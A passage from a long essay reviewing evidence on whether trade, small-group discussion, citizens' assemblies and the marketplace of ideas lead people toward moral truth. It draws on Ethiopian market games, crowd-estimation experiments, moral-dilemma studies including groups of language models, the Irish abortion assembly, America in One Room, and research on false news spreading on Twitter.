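Rustagi (revised August 2025) found a cleaner test in Ethiopia. The Arsi Oromo, a herding and forest-gathering people, had no trading towns until Emperor Menelik conquered them in the late nineteenth century. He built army camps on sites that were easy to defend, and the soldiers and their families attracted trade. When he died in 1913, the camps became markets. The markets' locations therefore had nothing to do with how well the local people cooperated. Rustagi compared members of the same clan who used the same market but lived at different distances from it.

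Rustagi had pairs of strangers play a game once, anonymously. Each had 6 Ethiopian birr and could contribute any part of it to a joint pot, although keeping it paid better. Each player stated how much they would give in response to every possible contribution by the other. Rustagi counted players as willing to cooperate if they gave more when the other player gave more. He also measured how much time people spent guarding the forest that their group managed, and how many months a year the group banned grazing there.

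Cooperation fell by 0.18 with each additional 1.1 hours' walk from the market, on a measure where someone who always matched the other player would score 1 and someone who ignored the other player would score 0. With the same added distance, people spent 6 fewer hours a month guarding the forest, and grazing bans were 0.8 months shorter. These differences are between 20% and 50% of the average.

In his explanation, trust mattered because the markets dealt mainly in livestock, and a buyer cannot easily tell whether a cow is sick. People who lived far from a market sold animals to neighbours they knew, and a cheat would have lost his reputation. People near the markets dealt with strangers, so they needed another reason to trust each other. By custom, the Oromo announce their clan when they meet, and the clan of a seller who cheated could be punished.

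Rustagi then looked at other markets, where people sold mainly goods that buyers could check more easily. Living near one of these markets had no effect on cooperation. The livestock markets also had a second trading day for such goods. People who came on livestock day cooperated more, but coming on the second day made no difference.

### An hour in the laboratory and a century of trade

The laboratory studies find that markets have little or no effect, or a small harmful one, while the comparisons between societies find a beneficial one. Both can be right, because an experiment cannot detect a lesson that all its participants learned before they arrived. Suppose that centuries of trade had taught Germans to respect strangers. Students in Bonn would bring this respect to the laboratory whether they were about to decide alone or to bargain, so comparing the two groups would not reveal it.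 An experiment can show only how an hour in a market changes the way people apply the norms they already have.

The studies also differ in whose treatment they measured. Henrich's and Rustagi's games measured how people treat someone they are dealing with, while the mouse, the leprosy patient and the unvaccinated child were third parties harmed by the deal. Montesquieu and Sandel could therefore both be right. A merchant might become scrupulous with his customers while he stops thinking about the miners who dig his ore.

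Studies that cover periods between an hour and several centuries could show whether the effects of trade grow, last or fade, which neither a single laboratory session nor old folklore can. Rustagi cites a 2019 study by Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo, who found that trading Israeli and Palestinian financial assets changed people's political attitudes in the short term, and a 2025 paper by Jha, Shayo and a third researcher on how such trading affects trust.

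### Moral truth, or what trade rewards?

In Rustagi's study, trade made people more cooperative only where buyers were easy to cheat. If trade helped people to see that cooperating with strangers is right, we might expect it to have this effect whatever they were selling. Whether buyers could inspect the goods predicted whether people helped to guard a forest, though it seems to have no bearing on whether they should. This suggests that people acquired the norm because it benefited them.

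A defender of markets could reply that people discover the value of honesty where dishonesty does the most damage. The Arsi also applied what they had learned in the market to looking after their forest. On the view that morality depends on what makes lives go well, this is real moral learning, since people who can trust strangers live better. It is less impressive on the realist view. Enke favours the theory that morality developed because it helped people to produce and exchange things. If that is right, Street's argument that moral judgments can survive without being true applies to the traders' norms too.

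It is harder to say whether universal values are an improvement. *Moral Boundaries* (Enke 2023) describes a German soup kitchen whose leader announced in 2018 that it would stop serving Syrian refugees and put Germans first. He had volunteered for twelve years and was not selfish, but he thought he owed more to his compatriots than to strangers. In Enke's account, universalists and people like him may have the same total concern for others but divide it differently, so neither group is by definition more moral. Philosophers still dispute which division is right, so evidence that trade makes people more universalist cannot show that it makes their values more correct.

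Trade gives people a reason to be honest with anyone who might buy from them again. It gives them no such reason to care about those who have nothing to exchange, such as farmed animals, people too ill to work, and people not yet born. It does even less for people who are bought and sold. The merchants who shipped slaves across the Atlantic dealt with strangers on three continents, and trust among them made that trade run more smoothly.

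People care about some of these beings anyway. More than half of those who decided alone in Bonn gave up 10 euros for a mouse that could never repay them, so they must have learned this concern somewhere else or been born with it. The comparisons between societies don't show whether trade strengthens or weakens this concern, because the games pair people who can both pay, and Enke's word counts don't record who received the help. A researcher could use Rustagi's method to find out, by comparing how Arsi who live near the markets and those who live far away treat beggars, widows without relatives, and cattle.

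## Laboratory groups: discussion compared with averaging separate opinions

In the market experiments, traders bargained over prices but never argued about whether to kill the mouse. Other researchers have compared discussion directly with averaging people's separate opinions. They can score both methods on factual questions, using factual accuracy as a proxy for moral truth. Because they can't score answers to moral questions, they can measure only how far discussion moves people's moral judgments.

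### Seeing other people's guesses and talking about them

Averaging might work less well when people's guesses influence one another. In 2011, Lorenz and colleagues found that when people could see one another's estimates, the estimates drew closer together without becoming more accurate.

Those people saw numbers but heard no reasons. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues let people talk. They asked 5,180 people in an auditorium eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and gave them 20 seconds to answer each. The audience then formed groups of five. Each group had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

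The researchers had complete answers from 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had an error 49% smaller than the average of all 1,400 separate first answers. Having a second try does not explain this, because on the questions nobody discussed, averages of the second answers improved by less than 3%.

The average of four group answers can be more accurate than the average of 1,400 individual guesses because averaging removes only the errors that differ between people. If people guess 50 metres too low on average, an error of about 50 metres remains however many guesses we average. Suppose that group answers are only 20 metres too low on average, with a standard deviation of 80 metres. The typical error of one group answer is then √(20² + 80²), or about 82 metres, which is worse than the crowd's. For the average of four groups, it is √(20² + 80²/4), or about 45 metres,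 which is better. These numbers are invented, but Navajas and colleagues did find that group answers were less biased than the average of the members' first guesses.

Discussion made answers more similar within each group but more different between groups. The average of the second answers from five people, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of every first answer in the auditorium. This favours many small discussions over one large one, which gives some support to people who distrust a single deliberating body.

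Other researchers have replicated the main result. In one replication, small groups of untrained people agreed on forecasts, and averaging the forecasts of as few as two groups did better than averaging 100 separate individual ones. In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) cite a 2022 review by Mercier and Claidière and note that most experiments find that discussion helps. The studies that find harm tend to rely on theory or simulation, or to show people others' opinions without letting them talk freely.

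### Breaking a problem into parts

Navajas and colleagues tested whether groups do well simply by combining their members' guesses cleverly. They applied seven rules for combining guesses to people's first answers, such as trusting the most confident member. The real groups did better than all seven.

In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) recorded 125 groups of four in online chatrooms. One group, asked to estimate the number of steps inside the Obelisk in Buenos Aires, compared it to a 20-floor building. They calculated 200 steps at ten per floor, then 300 at 15 per floor, and settled on 250. The true number is 206, so their first calculation was closer than their final answer. Another group, which mostly traded guesses, also settled on 250.

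Across all the chats, though, groups that broke the problem into parts made smaller errors. The correlation was weak (−0.20), and it might have arisen because better groups chose this method. The researchers therefore told 30 groups to break each problem into parts and another 30 to share and combine their guesses. The groups that broke problems into parts did better by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which was only just statistically significant. In a third experiment, 160 people used this method either alone or in groups of four. Both those alone and those in groups improved on their first answers, but those in groups improved more, by about 0.7 standard deviations compared with 0.3.

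### When discussion makes a group worse

Burdea and Woon asked 250 students to judge the truth of political and general statements, half of which were claims by politicians. Groups of five voted, and each member earned a dollar if the majority was right. Some groups voted without talking, and others could first exchange messages for up to three minutes. Overall, chat raised the share of correct group decisions from 53% to 60%.

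The researchers then classed a statement as easy if more than 60% of participants had leaned towards the right answer beforehand, and as hard if fewer than 40% had.

| Statements | Individual votes right, no chat | Group decisions right, no chat | Individual votes right, after chat | Group decisions right, after chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
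| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

On easy statements, chatting made group majorities less accurate, even though individual voters did no worse. By Condorcet's formula, if five people are each right 77% of the time and vote independently, their majority is right about 92% of the time, as the silent groups were. After chatting, individuals were right 81% of the time, so their majority would be right 95% of the time if they still voted independently. It was right only 83% of the time, because group members were now often wrong on the same statements.

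On hard statements, the same loss of independence did less damage, because when most people are wrong, a majority vote without discussion is wrong even more often than the individual voters are. Chat also led some people to the right answer. This analysis was exploratory, and the harm on easy statements was statistically clear only for the factual statements, and the gain on hard ones only for politicians' claims.

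Burdea and Woon also describe a 2019 experiment in which Morton and colleagues told people, without any discussion, how members of similar groups had answered. This information strengthened majorities whether they were right or wrong.

Most people in many past societies were wrong about slavery, which would make it a hard question in Burdea and Woon's sense. Discussion helped most on hard questions, though groups still got more than half of them wrong. But people considering a moral question don't know whether it is easy or hard in this sense, so they cannot tell whether to talk or vote in silence. Students with some relevant knowledge may also correct one another more easily than the townspeople who all learned the same thing about lepers.

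### Moral dilemmas in groups

The best-known finding on moral questions is that groups accept harm for a greater benefit more readily than individuals do. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, had people judge dilemmas alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again. In one dilemma, a journalist in Germany finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder. Publishing it would wreck a trade agreement that will create 10,000 jobs, so the journalist ignores it. Participants judged whether ignoring the evidence was morally acceptable.

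Groups were more accepting of such choices than their members had been on average, both face to face and online. Discussion did not change what people thought in private afterwards, and some had agreed to a group judgment that they did not hold themselves. Participants also reported less anxiety during and after the online discussions, and the researchers suggest that people find it less distressing to approve of breaking a moral rule when they are with others. In *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*, the doctoral thesis that includes these experiments, Keshmirian (2021) makes claims only about what people find acceptable, not about what is right.

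A group might approve of killing one person to save five because it cares more than individuals do about results, cares less about the rule against killing, or is less reluctant to act. Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, separated these motives with a statistical model, using dilemmas that vary which choice has the better results and which choice follows the moral rule. Groups were more sensitive than individuals to consequences, but did not differ in their sensitivity to moral rules or their reluctance to act.

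This experiment comes closer than the other moral experiments to testing whether groups track moral truth, because its dilemmas vary a morally relevant fact. Nearly everyone agrees that consequences matter, so a group that ignored them would be making a mistake. But people disagree about how much they matter. Someone who thinks that only total benefit counts will see the groups as wiser than individuals, while someone who thinks that killing an innocent person is wrong even to save five will think the groups gave the five too much weight. Both would accept the data, so the experiment cannot settle which of them is right.

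Discussion can also move people in other directions. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 experiment in which people who discussed how to divide limited resources moved away from equal shares and towards divisions that helped the worst-off. It also cites a 2014 study in which pairs of people became more willing to sacrifice one person to save many after researchers made them feel socially connected. If feeling connected is enough to cause this shift, then seeing the shift in a discussion is weak evidence that anyone heard a good argument.

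### Compromise and conformity

Two preregistered studies found no shift towards the greater benefit. In Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues*, participants considered ten dilemmas with two options each, rating how acceptable each option was and how strongly morality required it. In groups, people rated both options as more acceptable and less required than they had alone. They also moved towards their group's existing majority view.

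This looks like compromise. For example, one sister may think the family must tell their dying father the truth about his illness, while another thinks they must spare him. Neither will say that her sister's choice is required, but both may agree that either is acceptable. They can then stop arguing without learning which of them was right.

Compromise might also explain some of the earlier results. Keshmirian and colleagues asked only whether the choice with the greater benefit was acceptable, so if discussion makes people more tolerant of every option, their measure would show this as a shift towards the greater benefit. The explanation fits Rokosz and colleagues' results less well. A general tolerance of drastic action should have made groups seem less reluctant to act, but they did not.

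People also change their moral judgments without hearing any reasons. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, gave 2,159 people everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were at fault in a quarrel. Participants gave a verdict, and some then saw what share of the forum's users agreed with them. Among those who saw this, 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning the person switched sides or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in a control group that didn't see it. Seeing the split made other participants more confident, sometimes because they learned that they were in the majority.

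Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn (2023), in *Online Moral Conformity*, tested social pressure more directly. They asked 120 people to answer dilemmas about sacrificing someone, either alone or in a video meeting with strangers whom the researchers had told how to answer. They found that the strangers' answers influenced people's judgments.

Condorcet's theorem can justify moving towards the majority view when the judges are independent and competent. But the participants in the video meeting moved towards the views of strangers who were following a script.

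### What carries over from facts to morals

Groups that make good estimates about a staircase can probably also improve the factual part of a moral judgment. In the journalist's case, they could ask how likely the trade agreement is to collapse, how many of the 10,000 people would find jobs without it, and whether the foreign government would kill again if nobody exposed it. Members can bring different knowledge to each question, and later events could show who was right.

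It is less clear that groups can estimate how much justice for the murdered person should count against the jobs. On some views this question has a correct answer, but no one can check it, so a group doesn't find out when it settles on a bad one. If its members all learned the same mistaken attitude to murder or money, breaking the problem into parts would make their calculation more careful without removing the mistake.

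People's private views after a discussion can help to distinguish persuasion from conformity. In Navajas and colleagues' auditorium experiment, nobody had to keep the group's answer, but people moved towards it and their individual errors fell by 31%. In the moral studies, Keshmirian and colleagues' participants kept their original views, while Germar's changed theirs. So a moral discussion sometimes persuades people and sometimes only produces an agreement they abandon once alone. Even when it persuades them, the experimenters cannot tell whether the new views are better.

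### Groups of language models

Researchers have begun to run the same comparisons on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They can form a group from several copies of one member, something they can't do with people.

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each estimate the number of disks in a jar from a photograph, then discuss it in short messages until they agreed. The agreed answers were more accurate than the average of the three first answers, but still poor. The squared errors imply that a typical agreed answer was too high or too low by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 2.8 for the averages. The models also improved when they only saw one another's numbers, but by less.

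Three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion, whichever model it was. The same was true when copies reviewed scientific papers, with human reviewers' verdicts treated as the right answers. Google's model on its own estimated the disks more accurately than the mixed groups did, but Anthropic's was the strongest at reviewing papers, so one could not count on knowing the best model in advance.

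Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also had mixed groups of models forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. Groups again beat the average of separate forecasts, and their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a betting market, although the models had no information from the year before the tournament. Google's model on its own did better than the groups. The researchers did not test groups made up of copies of one model on forecasting, and they do not know whether their results hold for the most capable models.

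On moral dilemmas, however, copies of one model do influence each other. Keshmirian and colleagues (2025) tested six models by having two or three copies of the same model discuss dilemmas for six rounds. When a dilemma involved harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, every model rated the harm as more acceptable in a group than alone, though one did so clearly only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly for dilemmas with indirect harm, such as flipping a switch.

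The reasons differed between models. Some became more willing to break moral rules, and others gave more equal weight to strangers and people close to them. Groups of Llama 3.3 copies became more favourable to some choices with the worst overall results. Copies of one model have the same training, so they have little new information to share. Discussion did not make them more accurate on questions where researchers could check the answers, but it did change their moral verdicts. The two studies used different models and instructions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

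## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Participants in the laboratory experiments judged invented dilemmas, and nothing depended on what they decided. Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls instead ask ordinary citizens to spend days on real questions, such as immigration and abortion. What these participants endorse once informed is then used as a proxy for moral truth. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues) describes the ideal behind this measure as the attitudes people would hold if they had unlimited information and gave it unlimited reflection. A few days of discussion fall far short of that, so the question is whether they bring people's attitudes closer to the ideal or just change them.

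### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had time to consider it properly. Organisers draw a random sample of the population, because an open invitation would attract people with strong views. They survey the participants first, then give them a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. A committee of people with opposing views checks the briefing beforehand.

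At the event, participants discuss the proposals in small groups. Trained moderators raise the arguments on both sides and keep their own opinions to themselves. Each group also agrees on questions for panels of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, everyone confidentially answers the original questionnaire again. The groups never vote or try to reach a common position, which should reduce the pressure to conform. Where possible, a control group answers the questionnaire both times without attending, so researchers can separate the effect of the event from the effect of the week's news.

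In September 2019, 523 registered American voters completed a deliberative poll called America in One Room. They spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 proposals in groups of about 13. The control group had 844 people. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that Republicans and Democrats had been extremely divided on 26 of the proposals. By Sunday, the parties' average positions were closer on 22 of these, and on 20 the change clearly differed from the change in the control group.

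The table shows average support for six of the proposals, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

| Proposal | Republicans, before and after | Democrats, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to stay | 7.9 → 5.3 | 3.3 → 2.4 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.3 → 2.6 | 8.3 → 6.3 |
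| Give every newborn a government bond | 2.7 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.5 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.2 → 6.2 | 7.2 → 8.6 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.5 → 3.0 | 8.1 → 7.9 |

On these six proposals both parties moved in the same direction, whereas compromise would have moved them towards each other. On the first five, the gap narrowed because one party moved further. Democrats, for example, worried about the national debt and about setting one minimum wage for places with very different conditions. The shared shift looks more like persuasion than the general tolerance that Germar found in the laboratory, but it could also mean that the briefing or the experts leaned one way.

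Participants also felt warmer towards the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed.

### Why like-minded groups became more extreme

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion often pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned, which he calls group polarisation. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) tested this on 63 Colorado citizens in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within each side also became more alike. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*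 (2010), the same researchers add that this happened even when people stated their views anonymously.

One cause of group polarization is that people compare their views with those of the people around them. The other is the arguments they hear, which can polarize a group even if everyone reasons well. Suppose there are six good arguments for a carbon tax and six against. Each member of a liberal group knows two arguments for it and one against. Together they know all six arguments for the tax, but they all know the same argument against it. Once they have shared what they know, each has heard six arguments for the tax and one against. Everyone now supports the tax more confidently, and for a reason that seems sound to them.

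A deliberative poll changes several of these conditions at once. It puts people with different politics in the same group, provides arguments on both sides and has moderators make sure people discuss them. Sunstein (2000) acknowledged that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise, and he credited their setting and materials. Confidential questionnaires cannot be the main reason, because the Colorado groups polarised even in their anonymous answers. The materials alone are not enough either, since Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier polls, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. The Colorado and Dallas events differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show how much each feature contributes.

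For moral questions, the mixture of people is the most worrying feature to depend on, because a random sample contains different opinions only if the population does. In a random sample of free adults in Barbados around 1700, nearly everyone would have been on the same side about slavery, much like a group from Boulder or Colorado Springs. A briefing could have included the Quaker argument against slavery, but only if the organisers had thought it worth including.

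### The Irish assembly on abortion

In 1983, Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution. It acknowledged the right to life of the unborn, "with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother", and ruled out abortion in almost all cases. In 2016, parliament asked a Citizens' Assembly to consider the amendment, among other topics. The assembly had a chair and 99 members of the public, whom a polling company recruited to match the population by age, gender, social class and region.

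Its chair described the procedure to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2017). Members met over five weekends and heard 25 experts. She chose speakers she thought would be impartial, except in a session on ethics, where speakers argued for and against abortion. Members also heard from 17 advocacy groups and from six women whose pregnancies the amendment had affected. The public sent in more than 13,000 submissions, and staff prepared a random sample for members to discuss.

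The members then voted by secret ballot (Citizens' Assembly, 2017). They voted by 79 to 12 against keeping the constitutional provision in full. By 50 to 39 they chose to replace or amend it rather than delete it, and by 51 to 38 they recommended a new clause giving parliament explicit power to legislate on abortion. In the vote on what the law should allow, 64% supported abortion without restriction as to reasons. Of these, 48% wanted a limit of 12 weeks of pregnancy, 44% wanted 22 weeks, and 8% wanted no limit.

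In December 2017, an Oireachtas committee reported that it preferred to delete the provision outright. The government instead asked voters to replace it, much as the assembly had suggested. In May 2018, about 66% of voters approved the replacement, and the Oireachtas then allowed abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

### What agreement with the voters proves

The assembly's 64% and the electorate's 66%, which people often compare, come from votes on different questions. The electorate voted on whether to remove the constitutional provision and let parliament legislate. The closest assembly ballot was probably the 79 to 12 vote (87%) against keeping the provision in full. On that comparison, the assembly was considerably more willing than the public to change the constitution.

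Agreement in direction still suggests that the assembly was not a freak sample and that its members had not talked themselves into a view few others could accept. The legal scholar Eoin Carolan (2017), in *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*, judged that the assembly's recommendations were more liberal than a majority of the lower house would have proposed on their own. Politicians therefore learned something about the public, which they had apparently misjudged.

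It is harder to show that deliberation produced the result. Amnesty International, which campaigned for change, pointed out that the assembly's vote matched a poll Amnesty had commissioned in February 2016, months before the assembly first met. If the public already held this view, politicians might have learned the same thing from a good poll. The assembly had no control group, so its ballots cannot show how much the meetings changed members' minds.

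The assembly's agreement with the electorate also does not show that the assembly was right. About 67% of voters approved the Eighth Amendment in 1983, and almost the same share voted to remove it in 2018. An assembly that agreed with the electorate in 1983 would have reached the opposite conclusion. Unless the relevant facts had changed, at least one of these majorities was mistaken. People who believe that a foetus has a full right to life would add that those with the most at stake had no vote on either occasion, while people who reject that belief would say that the assembly rightly listened to women who had lived under the law. The endorsement of informed participants cannot settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whose endorsement should count.

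Voters' disagreement with an assembly proves just as little. In British Columbia, a citizens' assembly of about 160 people recommended a new voting system. Nearly 58% of voters supported it in 2005, short of the 60% the government required, and only 39% did in 2009, although the assembly's reasons were the same both times.

### Organisers and expectations

The people who run an assembly decide what it discusses, in what order, and which experts it hears. Carolan warns that enthusiasm for these events can make them easier for elites to manipulate. He also says that people who agree to take part probably have more time, interest and confidence than those who decline, and that experts may frame the discussion. Some members of the Irish assembly appeared to follow the commentary on Twitter during the meetings, and some complained of lobbying. The Pro Life Campaign called the assembly a "farce"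 that had given up any pretence of balance, according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*.

Defenders can reply that the members had considerable control. They asked for information on particular topics, they rewrote two of the draft ballot papers before voting, and anyone could watch those discussions online. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. These are good safeguards against open bias, but participants cannot notice when an argument is missing if nobody presented it. A stronger test would give two random samples the same question, with different organisers for each, and compare their verdicts. If the verdict depended on who wrote the briefing, the process would not be tracking moral truth.

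Participants may also work out which answer the organisers would like. The Dallas results give some evidence against a simple political lean, because people moved to the left on four of the five subjects but to the right on the economy, where the change was one of the largest. A critic could answer that each subject has its own respectable opinion, such as sympathy for refugees or caution about public spending. Opinion also moved in favour of undocumented immigrants, although the sample included none because only registered voters could take part. Some participants had undocumented relatives or friends and talked about them, so others may have learned a morally relevant fact, or may have felt that it would be unkind to disagree.

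### Do the effects last?

If participants in Dallas had only been polite, we would expect them to return to their old opinions once they got home. When Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again in July 2020 (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024), participants had moved most of the way back, and the remaining difference from the control group seemed to have disappeared.

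Fishkin and colleagues reply that a consultation is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh, so it doesn't matter if they later forget them. This is a fair defence if the participants did forget, because their opinion on the Sunday would then be the better informed one. But if they changed back because they were no longer among strangers whose approval they wanted, the later opinion is more likely to be their own. The follow-up doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it also took place after months of a bitter election campaign.

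One difference did remain a year after the event. In October 2020, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. If everyone had chosen one of the two, that would be about 12 more Biden voters in every hundred. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group, were more likely to think their opinions worth hearing, and knew more about who controlled Congress.

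Their own estimates leave much of this gap unexplained. The shift in policy views over the weekend raised the probability of voting for Biden by only about two percentage points, or six among people with middling views. The two groups began with similar backgrounds and attitudes to opponents, but people willing to travel to Dallas to discuss politics may differ from others in ways that a questionnaire misses. Even if the weekend caused the whole difference, participants could have become more engaged voters without becoming wiser.

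### Reaching more people

A few hundred people can deliberate on behalf of a country, but everyone else still votes without having heard the arguments. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed a national holiday, Deliberation Day, on which the whole electorate would meet in small groups. A cheaper method is to hold the discussions online, moderated by software. Fishkin and colleagues report that one such platform has handled up to 1,000 people in 104 groups. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues ask whether automated discussions could make voters more deliberative.

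The organisers say that the effect on voting appeared again after a 2021 event on climate and energy. Their article in Persuasion, *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, also says that all 26 of the divisive proposals in the 2019 poll became significantly less divisive. In the published study, that was true only among people who started at the two ends of the scale, so independent researchers should also check the claim about the 2021 event.

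Language models can also do part of the work of deliberation. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) reports tests of a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in small groups, and each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and presented the one that would do best in a vote among the members. The members then wrote criticisms, and the system revised the statement. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their views also moved closer together, and the revised statements took account of the minority's objections.

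This process is quicker than a weekend of meetings, and nobody can dominate the conversation. But the members never spoke to one another, so it is partly a way of combining separate opinions. It also aims to find wording that the members will endorse. That is useful for neighbours who have to settle a dispute, and it may give the minority a better hearing than a human chair would, but it does not bring in anyone the group leaves out.

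## What spreads in public debate: the marketplace of ideas tested

Most moral argument takes place without the balanced briefing and moderator that a citizens' assembly gives its hundred or so members. In newspapers, churches, bars and online, listeners decide for themselves what to believe and repeat, and nobody chooses which opinions win. Many defenders of free speech think that this open competition, which they call the marketplace of ideas, brings out the truth. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on news, using fact-checkers' verdicts as a stand-in for moral truth. For moral opinions, they have mostly counted how often people share them, which measures how widely the opinions spread rather than whether they are true.

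### Milton, Mill and Holmes

In *Areopagitica* (1644), the English poet John Milton attacked a rule that books needed a licence before printing. He pictured Truth and Falsehood wrestling, and asked who had ever known Truth to lose a fair fight. His confidence was religious, since he thought truth second in strength only to God. He would not have extended the same tolerance to Catholics.

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that fallible people need others to correct them. He also argued that silencing even a false opinion does harm, because people who never have to defend the accepted opinion forget the reasons for it, and in time forget what it means. This argument would hold even if debate never changed anyone's mind.

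Mill also called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood, and said that the Reformation had broken out at least twenty times before Luther and been put down each time. He claimed only that people tend to rediscover a true opinion over the ages, until it reappears at a time when it can escape persecution and grow strong.

The market comparison comes from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. In 1919, he dissented when the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of people who had distributed leaflets against American intervention in Russia. Shiffrin, in *Marketplace of Ideas*, quotes his view that the best test of an idea's truth is its power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". Holmes added that the American constitution, like all life, was an experiment.

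His sentence could mean that acceptance is evidence of truth, or that truth is simply whatever people come to accept. The second reading makes the claim true by definition, but it implies that slavery was right for as long as most free people accepted it. Only the first reading bears on whether open debate finds moral truth. On that reading the claim could be wrong, so we need some reason to think that people accept true opinions more readily than false ones.

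### What the competition would have to reward

For open debate to favour true opinions, listeners would have to hear rival opinions, be able to check them, and lose something by being wrong. A farmer who trusts a bad weather forecaster, for example, loses his hay and stops listening to him.

In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), the philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox took the claim to be that people will hold more true beliefs if market forces alone regulate speech. They argued that this rests on a misunderstanding of perfectly competitive markets, which efficiently supply what people are willing to pay for. Such a market will supply as many vegetables as people want to buy, which may be fewer than they need to stay healthy. Similarly, if readers would rather be flattered than informed, competing newspapers will flatter them. Real markets are also imperfect.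 A newspaper that pays for a long investigation cannot stop its rivals from repeating the findings, for example, so newspapers may investigate too little.

Goldman and Cox compared the free market with an adversarial system, such as a court, where both sides get a hearing and rules keep out some misleading evidence. *The Worst Test of Truth*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, argues that laws against mail fraud and rules for selling securities are based on the assumption that markets are especially bad at identifying the truth. Governments therefore police information more strictly in commerce than elsewhere.

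Defenders can reply that people want the truth when they bear the consequences of their mistakes, and that a free market's flaws do not show that a regulator would do better. Both replies are reasonable, but the first is weakest on moral questions, where the consequences of a mistake often fall on somebody else.

The legal scholar Robert Post argues that to find out whether nicotine causes cancer, a society needs both free exchange and scientific standards that rank some judgments above others. His argument is hard to apply to morals because there is no profession whose moral judgments most people accept.

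Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, thinks that competition can make things worse. People benefit from holding certain beliefs, such as by gaining comfort or a sense of belonging, but they can believe only what they can find some justification for. When many people want to believe the same thing, others compete to supply justifications in return for money or status. Williams uses political media as his example. If he is right, stronger competition would produce more convincing justifications without making the beliefs any truer. On this view, planters who wanted to believe that slavery was kind would have rewarded the preachers and pamphleteers who argued for that belief most convincingly.

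But the need for a justification also limits self-deception, because a belief becomes harder to keep when critics can refute the available arguments for it. People with different wishes will adopt opposing justifications, and someone with no stake can compare them. So Williams's argument counts most against the marketplace of ideas when nearly everyone whose views are heard wants the same conclusion, as in a slave colony.

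### True and false stories on Twitter

Whether truth has an advantage is easiest to test with news, because fact-checkers can judge which stories are true. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, studied about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017. They looked for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking websites, then traced the original tweet and everyone who had retweeted it. The websites agreed on 95% to 98% of verdicts.

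False stories spread further and faster than true ones. Retweet chains of true stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of chains of false stories routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. People were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, even after accounting for the age, activity and following of the account that posted it. Automated accounts did not explain the difference, because they sped up true and false stories about equally.

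Vosoughi and colleagues suggest novelty as one explanation. They found that false stories differed more than true ones from what roughly 5,000 users had seen in the previous 60 days. Replies to false stories also expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. Sharing surprising news is sensible if the news is true, but people who invent stories can make them as surprising as they like because they aren't limited to what happened.

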